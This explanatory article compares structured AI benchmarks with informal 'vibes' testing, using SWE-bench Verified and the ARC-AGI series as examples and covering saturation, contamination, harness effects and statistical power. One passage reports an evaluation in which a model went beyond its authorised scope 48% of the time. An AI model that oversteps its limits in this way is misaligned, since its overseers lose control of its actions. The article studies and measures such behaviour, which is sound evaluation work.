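# Why AI evaluations are multiplying, and how structured benchmarks compare with informal "vibes" testing

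## What a benchmark is and what a vibe test is

An AI evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence model can do. Someone gives the model a task, and a person or a program judges how well it did. Evaluations range from multiple-choice exams to simulated projects that last weeks. A benchmark is a structured evaluation, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, that evaluators run the same way on different models. A vibe test is an informal evaluation in which a person picks the prompts (the instructions the model receives) and judges the results by their own standards. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that benchmark scores are central to how companies launch and market new models. Many people who use the models every day still judge them by informal impressions.

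One small software bug is enough to show how each method works.

### The bug as a benchmark item

Django, a popular toolkit for building websites in Python, checks usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` matches just before a final line break as well as at the end of the text, so a username ending in a line break would pass. Grosse reported this to Django's maintainers in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and suggested replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, which match only at the very start and end of the text.

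That report is now an item, meaning one task or question, in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the fix that the project accepted. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that software developers checked by hand for clear wording and fair tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) rejects it as a measure of the best models, but its workings are public, so it is easy to examine.

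The model under test gets the text of the bug report and Django's code from before the fix, as Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). The evaluator holds back the human fix and two sets of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the buggy code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In this example, they try names that end in a line break. "Pass-to-pass" tests already pass and should keep passing, which guards against a fix that breaks something else.

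The research group Epoch AI runs this benchmark on new models and describes the set-up in *SWE-bench Verified*. The prompt contains the bug report, the available tools, an instruction not to alter the tests, and a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The harness, which engineers also call a scaffold, is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts. Epoch's harness runs a loop where the model takes one action, such as searching for a file or running a command, sees the result, and takes another. This counts as an agentic evaluation because the model works through many steps with tools instead of giving one answer. To block some ways of cheating, the harness also cuts the network connection and deletes the part of the project's history that came after the bug report, because that part contains the human fix.

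*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarises how two systems handled this item. System A found the right file, changed the two faulty lines, and wrote a test script, which crashed because some Django settings were missing. A second script also crashed, but a third worked. System A then submitted its patch without running Django's own tests and left all three scripts behind. Its log for this two-line fix is nearly 99,000 characters long. System B made the same two edits, ran 494 of Django's existing tests, and left no stray files.

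The last piece is the grader, which decides whether an answer counts. For SWE-bench it is a program that applies the model's changes and runs both sets of tests. An item counts as solved only if every test passes, with no partial credit and no marks for tidiness. The tests check what the code does, so differently written patches can both be right. For example, Django's maintainers kept the old mark at the start of the pattern and changed only the one at the end, because the old and new opening marks behave identically in this setting. Tests can still be too narrow. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that OpenAI found tests that require one particular way of writing the code and so reject other correct solutions.

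The score is the average over all items. In Johnson and Helm's notation, with $M$ items,

$$y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}[s_j],$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the system solves item $j$ and 0 if it fails. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over repeated runs, because the same model can solve an item on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. With 500 items, each one is worth a fifth of a percentage point. The username bug therefore counts exactly as much as the hardest problems in the set, three of which the human checkers thought would take an experienced engineer more than four hours.

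Two choices made before the run, how to count attempts and which harness to use, can change a benchmark score considerably. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which would succeed on three tries in a row only about 42% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in three tries is about 98%. Brand and Denain report that one Claude model's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% when it ran in a custom-built harness. A score measures the model and its harness together, so the maintainers of SWE-bench also publish a ranking in which every model runs in the same minimal harness.

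### The same bug as a vibe test

Suppose a developer maintains a small online shop's sign-up page, and two customers have usernames that look the same. The developer pastes the relevant code into two rival models and asks each, in one irritated sentence, how this could happen.

Both models find the stray line break. One gives a two-line fix and a short explanation of the dollar sign. The other gives the same fix inside a rewritten version of the whole file, with a lecture on input validation. The developer tries the short fix, sees that it works, and after this ten-minute trial decides to use that model for the rest of the week.

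*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of users and a collection of public model comparisons. It defines vibe testing by two things the developer did here without thinking about it. People adapt the input, choosing the task, how much background to give and how vague to be. They also adapt the criteria, which usually include correctness, clarity, tone, the mental effort of reading the answer, and how well the result fits into the work at hand.

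This developer would have noticed System A's three leftover scripts, which a grader that only runs tests would not penalise. The trial also included the vague question, whereas SWE-bench Verified's checkers removed unclear bug reports. But the developer tested the fix on perhaps three names. If the fix had locked out every customer who writes in Cyrillic, someone typing English names would not have found out that afternoon. Pass-to-pass tests exist to catch such accidents.

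### What separates the two

Benchmarks and vibe tests differ in who chooses the tasks, who judges the answers, whether anyone can repeat the test, and whether outsiders can check it. Several familiar kinds of evaluation fall between the two.

| Form | Who chooses the tasks | Who judges | Can it be repeated? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam with an answer key | The test's authors | The key | Yes, with some variation between runs | Yes, if items and answers are public |
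| Expert marking by rubric | The authors, often with specialists | Experts using written criteria | Largely, though experts may disagree | Partly: other experts can re-mark the answers |
| Crowd vote | Thousands of users | The same users | Only in aggregate, since the prompts keep changing | Partly, if the organisers release the votes |
| Personal set of prompts | One user, in advance | That user | Yes, by its owner | Only if the owner publishes it |
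| One-off vibe test | One user, on the spot | That user | Hardly | Hardly |

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade open-ended work, such as an essay, that can't have an answer key. Crowd votes are usually pairwise, meaning that a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, in effect applies a shared scoring rule to a great many vibe tests. As NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* describes, users chat with two models without knowing which is which, and the site adds up the results of tens of thousands of conversations.

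Each of the four properties is a matter of degree. Even benchmarks are not perfectly repeatable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that a model's answers vary between runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The network, which links government evaluators from ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, therefore advises testers to keep complete logs and record the exact model version and settings. Without those records, outsiders have to take a published score on trust. A blogger's vibe test comparing two models is easier to check than such a score if the blogger posts the prompts and both models' full replies.

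Evaluators sometimes keep their test data secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme that tests models on data outsiders have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Secrecy makes it less likely that a model has already seen the questions, but it also prevents the public from checking them for mistakes.

### Saturation, contamination and construct validity

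Three terms for the weaknesses of benchmarks recur throughout the subject.

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. In an online discussion that kmdupree opened under the title *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a co-creator of SWE-bench called the Verified set "now saturated at 93.9%". If two models score 93% and 94% on it, they differ by five items. Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10% of the items, or 25 to 50, are faulty, so a one-point lead may not reflect any difference in coding ability. The co-creator added that models further down still have room to grow, so a benchmark that is saturated for the leading models can still be useful for comparing weaker ones.

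Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Django's code is public, and any recent copy of it in the training data includes the repaired username pattern. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of contamination by showing models an item's identification number and a few fragments of the bug report, with no access to the code. Human experts then checked the replies for details that the prompt had not revealed. Every model tested produced such details on more than 65% of the items. Some of that could be general familiarity, since anyone who knows Django can guess which file handles usernames. But each model recalled specifics of the actual fix or its tests on at least 18% of the items, which is stronger evidence of contamination.

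Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. People often read SWE-bench Verified as a test of software engineering. Brand and Denain found that nearly half its items come from Django, 87% are bug fixes, and the human checkers judged that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. A high score is good evidence that a model can repair small, well-described bugs in famous Python projects. The benchmark does not test whether a model can design a new system or work out what a confused client wants.

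### Who uses evaluations, and for what

Developers use benchmarks the most. They run them repeatedly while building a model, because a test that stays the same shows whether the latest change helped. Informal testing often comes first. Anthropic says that its coding tool Claude Code began with quick feedback from employees and outside users, and that the team later added evaluations, first for narrow matters such as concision and then for harder ones such as over-engineered code. In Anthropic's experience, informal testing stops being enough when users complain that a product feels worse and the team has no way to confirm it. Tests that a model nearly always passes are also useful to developers. They don't help rank the leading models, but a sudden drop in the score means that something has broken.

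Buyers want to know which model suits them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports, but acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. A company whose private code is in a language other than Python may learn little from a model's results on Django, a Python framework. Some firms therefore write their own tests, and Anthropic claims that teams with such tests can move to a new model in days, while others need weeks. Individual buyers choosing a subscription usually just try the model.

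Researchers use benchmarks to track progress over years. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench. The 2026 figure is 93.9%, an enormous change even though it comes from the smaller, cleaner set and far better harnesses. Memories of how a chatbot felt in 2023 couldn't replace the earlier score. OpenAI has also used SWE-bench Verified to track and forecast coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

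Officials use evaluations to judge risk. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", a label that brings extra duties for the developer. Government evaluators may also want to know how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Officials have particular reason to want tests that outsiders can check and repeat, because a company that disputes a finding will want to see the test and run it again.

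## Why the number of evaluations keeps growing

A company that launches a model now has hundreds of tests to choose from. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Nearly three quarters of those benchmarks had come out in the previous three years. The number keeps growing partly because old tests stop being useful, but also because companies pick tests that suit them, models gain abilities that older tests don't measure, and regulators and testing firms add their own.

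### Tests that no longer separate the leaders

When the five best models all score about 95% on a benchmark, anyone who wants to know which is best needs a harder one. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured this saturation by comparing the top five scores on each of 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were that saturated.

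Their measure starts from the gap between the best model's score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best model's score, $s_5$. They divide the gap by its standard error, an estimate of how much it could vary by chance because the test has a limited number of items:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad S = \exp(-R^2).$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high".

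The effective number of items, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is by default the square root of the actual number. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and without this discount the largest would have such small errors that they would hardly ever look saturated.

On a 400-item benchmark, the best model might score 95% and the fifth-best 93%, a difference of eight items. By default, the 400 items count as 20, so the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, $R$ is 0.27 and $S$ is 0.93, which is very high saturation. If all 400 items count, the same scores give a standard error of 1.7 points, an $R$ of 1.19 and an $S$ of 0.24, which Akhtar and colleagues would label "low".

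The headline figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the discount. When Akhtar and colleagues removed it, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The order from most to least saturated barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is a decent guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others.

The undiscounted label can mislead too. In the example, a gap of 1.19 standard errors is well short of the 1.96 that statisticians usually require to call a difference real. The top five models are hard to tell apart on either calculation, even though the index labels one of the results "low".

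The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. A test on which five models are stuck at around 10% would get a high value, even though it is too hard for all of them. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and admit that it is often difficult to distinguish from saturation in practice.

A benchmark's age and its number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation, but both findings need some caution. The average saturation index rises only from 0.51 for the newest group to 0.60 for the oldest, a trend that is not statistically significant by itself. The link with size comes partly from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index.

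Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to hold up better than others of a similar age.

People rarely stop using a saturated benchmark when a replacement comes out, because the old one is still useful for testing weaker models and catching faults. New benchmarks therefore usually add to the total.

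### Which scores companies show

Developers rarely report results on the same benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, including 89 that appeared in a single launch. The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. It appeared in fewer than half the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

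Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks now serve as marketing tools as much as scientific ones. Their most persuasive evidence is how companies label benchmarks. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. Some developers listed it under "Reasoning", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between launches, even though the test still didn't measure cost.

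They also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. Criticism seems to do little to reduce the use of a popular test. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in that year's announcements came after that report.

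However, much of the fragmentation could arise without salesmanship. About 65 of the 231 benchmarks came out during 2025, so other developers had only months to adopt them. Newness can't be the whole explanation, because even if each of those 65 had only one user, 81 older single-user benchmarks would remain.

The developers also make different products. The published list of tests, *benchmarking cultures 25*, includes FLEURS, which tests speech recognition, and GEdit Bench, which tests image editing. A company with no image editor has no GEdit Bench score to report. Self-made tests look the most suspicious, but they make up at most 36 of the 146 tests.

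It's impossible to tell from the data how much of the pattern is marketing, because Baack and colleagues recorded what companies chose to announce. Testing directly for cherry-picking would require the results that companies obtained but left out. The labelling evidence is harder to explain innocently, since a new model doesn't require a new name for a test.

Two OpenAI launches show how fast the choice of benchmarks can change. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" three tests, scoring 98% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. OpenAI's charts for the GPT-6.2 launch in November covered nine benchmarks, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The nine include none of those three tests and none of the fifteen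 most popular benchmarks of 2025.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major release at length, thinks OpenAI chose the charts to flatter its models. On most of them, Anthropic's best models reach similar top scores, but OpenAI's reach any given score at a much lower price. He may well be right, but a disinterested company would also have dropped a test on which its last model scored 100%.

### Longer tasks and new abilities

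Some new evaluations exist because models do things that older evaluations could not test. MMLU, a popular exam from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, each with four options. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, added six more wrong options to each question and more university-level problems, but models still answer by picking a letter.

Adding more such questions can't show whether a model can use a computer. To test that, evaluators have to supply a computer with files and programs on it, and a grader that inspects the result. OSWorld 2.0 is one such test, and OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes for each task. AA-Briefcase and Agents' Last Exam are longer still, with simulated projects on a scale of weeks. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, uses task length as its unit of measurement, in a method called the time horizon.

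The longer the tasks in an evaluation, the more decisions evaluators have to make. They choose which tools the model gets, what it may remember, when to stop it and how to grade a result that could be right in many different ways. So two teams testing the same ability can easily build quite different benchmarks.

The announcements from 2025 show this change. All 12 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues classed as tests of strategic planning came out that year, as did 7 of the 13 that test how well a model combines several tools. Only 8 of the 51 mathematics benchmarks came out in 2025.

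Covering more languages adds tests in a similar way. Developers can translate an existing exam, as OpenAI did when it turned MMLU into the multilingual MMMLU, and compare scores across languages. But a translated exam about American law measures little of what a model knows about Basque culture. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) describes separate tests that researchers have built for Hungarian, Czech, Polish and Basque. These test a single language in more depth but usually can't show how well a model handles several, so anyone who wants to measure both needs both kinds of test.

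Long tasks are expensive to write and run, so benchmarks made of them tend to have few items. With few items, the scores have large errors, which by Akhtar and colleagues' reasoning makes it harder to separate the leading models. This drawback in turn adds to the growth in the number of evaluations.

### Regulators, safety teams and testing firms

Some tests exist because a law or a company's own rules require them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models classified as having "systemic risk". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

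Company policies are often more specific about the dangers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the GPT-6.2 system card, the safety document released with the model. The card has separate assessments of biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement, and it covers resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Launch publicity hardly ever mentions tests like these. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark of bias, harm or safety among their 231, so a count based on announcements leaves out a whole class of evaluations.

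Saturation is a more serious problem for tests of dangerous abilities than for tests used to choose a product. A company choosing between two good coding models can accept a tie at 98%. But when a model fails an easy hacking exercise, evaluators have some reason to think that it can't carry out a difficult attack. Once it passes, they lose that reassurance and need a harder exercise to find out how far its ability goes.

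Accidents also lead to new tests. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI adds in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is good news for the situations OpenAI tested, but because no model can improve on it, OpenAI will need harder cases to find out whether the next model is any safer.

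Firms and research groups that test other companies' models also add to the number of evaluations. Two launch announcements may have hardly any tests in common, which makes it hard for a buyer to compare the models. An outside tester can run every model through the same set, but several such organisations now exist, each with its own idea of what to measure. Lambert (2026) already writes of a "benchmarking industry" in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*. Developers then use the testers' results in their own publicity. OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2, for example, included indices from two outside testers, Artificial Analysis and Vals.

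GDPx is a good example of how new tests come about. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a newsletter about chips and AI, released it on 1 November 2026. It has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, explain that most tests of agents cover a single field. They think broader tests, such as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, choose their fields badly, by share of the economy or from an official catalogue of occupations. In their view, a test of the best models should focus on work valuable enough to justify their cost.

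This is a disagreement about what is worth measuring, and a better version of GDPval wouldn't have resolved it. The disagreement produced another benchmark, and the same article, published less than four weeks after version 1, advertises for staff to help make version 2 "the world's best benchmark".

Kan and colleagues see GDPx's difficulty as its main strength. The best model scored 12% on release day, and they expect the remaining headroom to keep the test useful. They call Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated, though OpenAI had featured it at the launch of GPT-6 Astra less than three months earlier.

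But a benchmark with plenty of headroom can still have too few tasks to rank the leading models with confidence. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx with 19.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. If each of the 206 tasks is scored pass or fail, the standard error of that 2.9-point gap is about 3.8 points.

### Benchmarks as training targets

Benchmarks lose their usefulness faster because developers use them to decide what to work on, as well as to measure models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that a grader scores highly more likely. This requires many tasks and an automatic way to score them, and a benchmark is a small, public sample of both.

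A company can benefit from this without training on the actual test items, by commissioning thousands of similar tasks and training on those. Baack and colleagues treat this as a milder problem than contamination. Some of the improvement will be real, since a model that has practised fixing thousands of bugs is probably better at fixing bugs, but some may only be skill at the test's particular format. It isn't possible to tell from the score alone how much of the improvement is real.

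Lambert writes that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks. If so, each good new test will probably stop being informative as scores rise, and someone will have to write a replacement.

Akhtar and colleagues think this repeated optimisation helps explain why older benchmarks are more saturated, but acknowledge that their analysis can't identify the cause. Older benchmarks may also be more saturated because models have improved since they were written. Someone who wrote a test in 2021, for example, set its difficulty for the models of that year.

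### The ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI benchmarks illustrate most of these forces. AI researcher François Chollet devised the original puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge, and people find them fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle.

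In March 2025 the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation announced a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. It kept only puzzles that at least two untrained members of the public had solved. It also held an open competition to beat the benchmark, which attracted 1,455 teams that year. The best team scored 24%. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Six months later Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%.

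The competitors caught up too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in December 2026 scored 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% mark that ended the competition's format.

The foundation was already working on a successor. Its list of posts shows it publishing lessons from a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025, five months after it announced ARC-AGI-2. The full version followed in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve all of the games, while the best models scored below 1% at launch.

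The scoring is stricter than that comparison suggests. It takes into account how a player's number of moves compares with the median among people who completed the same level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The scores then rose very quickly:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
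|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | no score listed |
| Early July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Late July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The two figures in the last rows come from a dispute about the harness. ARC Prize had deliberately used the same plain one for every company. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that this harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again from scratch each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

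OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built to beat the benchmark but considers general settings that any customer can use fair. ARC Prize now publishes results from both a standard harness and an adapted one. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness compares models on equal terms, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The adapted harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapted run cost about $19,000,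 compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. According to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC Prize's results table lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, but Mowshowitz reports 79% on the standard harness in another review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore leads with the adapted harness, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard one. The adapted scores are probably more useful to buyers whose software will use the makers' own memory features, and the standard scores to anyone who wants to know how the models perform without that help.

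ARC-AGI-3 is therefore close to saturated in the adapted version, while scores can still rise in the standard one. ARC-AGI-1 is clearly saturated, although Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. Ten of the entries that ARC Prize lists between June and November 2026 all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. With no gap between first and fifth, the saturation index is 1, with or without the discount.

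Weaker models still struggle with the newer tests. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize still reports all three. For frontier models, people are already looking to the next test. Mowshowitz quotes one reaction to the November results, "arc-agi-3 is dead / long live arc-agi-4". ARC Prize is considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and come up with open-ended innovations. It won't be able to set the standard for those abilities by testing a few hundred members of the public.

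## The case for structured benchmarks

Supporters of structured benchmarks can accept that tests such as ARC-AGI quickly lose their usefulness and still argue that, while a test remains useful, its fixed conditions make scores comparable. If two models get different scores, the reason can't be that one had easier questions or a more lenient judge. If the evaluator also keeps the harness and the number of attempts the same, the most likely remaining explanation is a difference between the models.

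Publishing a benchmark's conditions lets other people object to them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the items, repeats, graders and weights behind the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. For example, 40 physics problems, run five times each, make up 10% of the index. A language model checks the answers to HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so anyone who distrusts that grader knows which part of the index to discount. OpenAI could challenge the ARC-AGI-3 harness because that test's conditions were published too.

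Structured benchmarks can be audited, unlike vibe tests that nobody recorded. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of a set of German bank records, dating from 1994, that machine-learning researchers have long used to test programs that sort customers into good and bad credit risks. Groemping tracked down the papers that described where the data came from and found that the documentation misdescribed eight variables. Anyone who followed it would have mistaken tenants for home owners. Groemping published a corrected version in 2019, but an audit doesn't help much if people ignore it, and the faulty version has still been widely used.

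### How many tasks it takes

The statistical argument is probably the hardest for informal testers to answer. Suppose one model can solve 60% of the tasks a user cares about and another can solve 70%, which is a big difference in practice. The user tries each model on five separate tasks and picks the one that solves more.

The weaker model wins outright about 25% of the time, and about 25% of trials end in a tie. The user therefore has only an even chance of seeing the better model come out ahead. More tasks help, but slowly:

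| Tasks per model | Weaker model ahead | Tie | Stronger model ahead | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 25% | 50% | Very small |
| 20 | 20% | 11% | 69% | 10% |
| 50 | 12% | 5% | 83% | 18% |
| 100 | 6% | 2% | 92% | 32% |
| 350 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 80% |

The last column matters because the user doesn't know beforehand that there is a real difference to find. A test at the usual 5% significance level raises a false alarm in one case out of twenty when the models are equally good. Its power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. The number of tasks that each model needs is then

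$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_B-p_A)^2} = \frac{7.85\times(0.24+0.21)}{0.10^2}\approx 353.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. Running 350 tasks on each of two models is too much work for a quick informal test. Someone choosing a model for the week may reasonably accept a higher risk of error, but a company choosing one for thousands of employees probably shouldn't.

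*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how evaluators should report this uncertainty. It treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, and the goal is to estimate how the model would do on the whole pool. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the fraction answered correctly and $n$ is the number of questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. A model that solves 60% of 350 tasks has a standard error of 2.6 points, so its interval runs from about 55% to 65%.

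Miller illustrates the method with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics test. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a coding test, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which covers school mathematics in several languages. Although Dreadnought's two leads are larger, Galleon's is the only one that chance can't easily explain in Miller's analysis. This is because MATH has 5,000 questions and HumanEval has only 164. MGSM has 2,500, but they are 250 questions in different translations, and a model that fails a question in French is likely to fail it in German too.

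In results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that correcting for related questions nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM and tripled it on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

#### Giving both models the same items

An evaluator can get a more precise comparison simply by giving both models the same items. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, that explanation disappears, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. The variance of the difference between two models' scores is

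$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance at the end is large when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. They usually do to some extent, so pairing shrinks the error without extra tasks. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score alone. On that basis, separating the 60% model from the 70% one takes about 180 shared tasks instead of a separate set of 353 for each model.

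Some close results remain inconclusive even with pairing. On GDPx, Wang's rule would reduce the standard error of GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9-point lead from 3.8 points to about 2.7, so the lead would still be only slightly larger than one standard error.

Repeating the test can help too, because some of the error comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Wang calls this prediction noise, and calls the error that comes from which questions happen to be in the test data noise. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise. On HumanEval, two models that score around 50% need to be about 11 points apart for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs can be prohibitively expensive for week-long simulated projects.

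Many published benchmark results ignore these methods. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. Supporters of benchmarks can reply that outsiders could detect these errors only because someone had kept the results. A vibe test is at least as noisy, and five remembered impressions are too few to calculate how noisy it is.

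### A fault that casual trials miss

To test whether a model admits when it doesn't know something, a user has to find questions the model can't answer. The user must also already know the right answers, because a confident guess reads just like a fact. Ten everyday questions may not include any that a leading model can't answer.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built for this purpose at Artificial Analysis. An automated system wrote 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software. The model being tested has no search engine and is told to answer only if it is confident. One question requires the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't sure counts as not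 attempted. Another model grades the answers.

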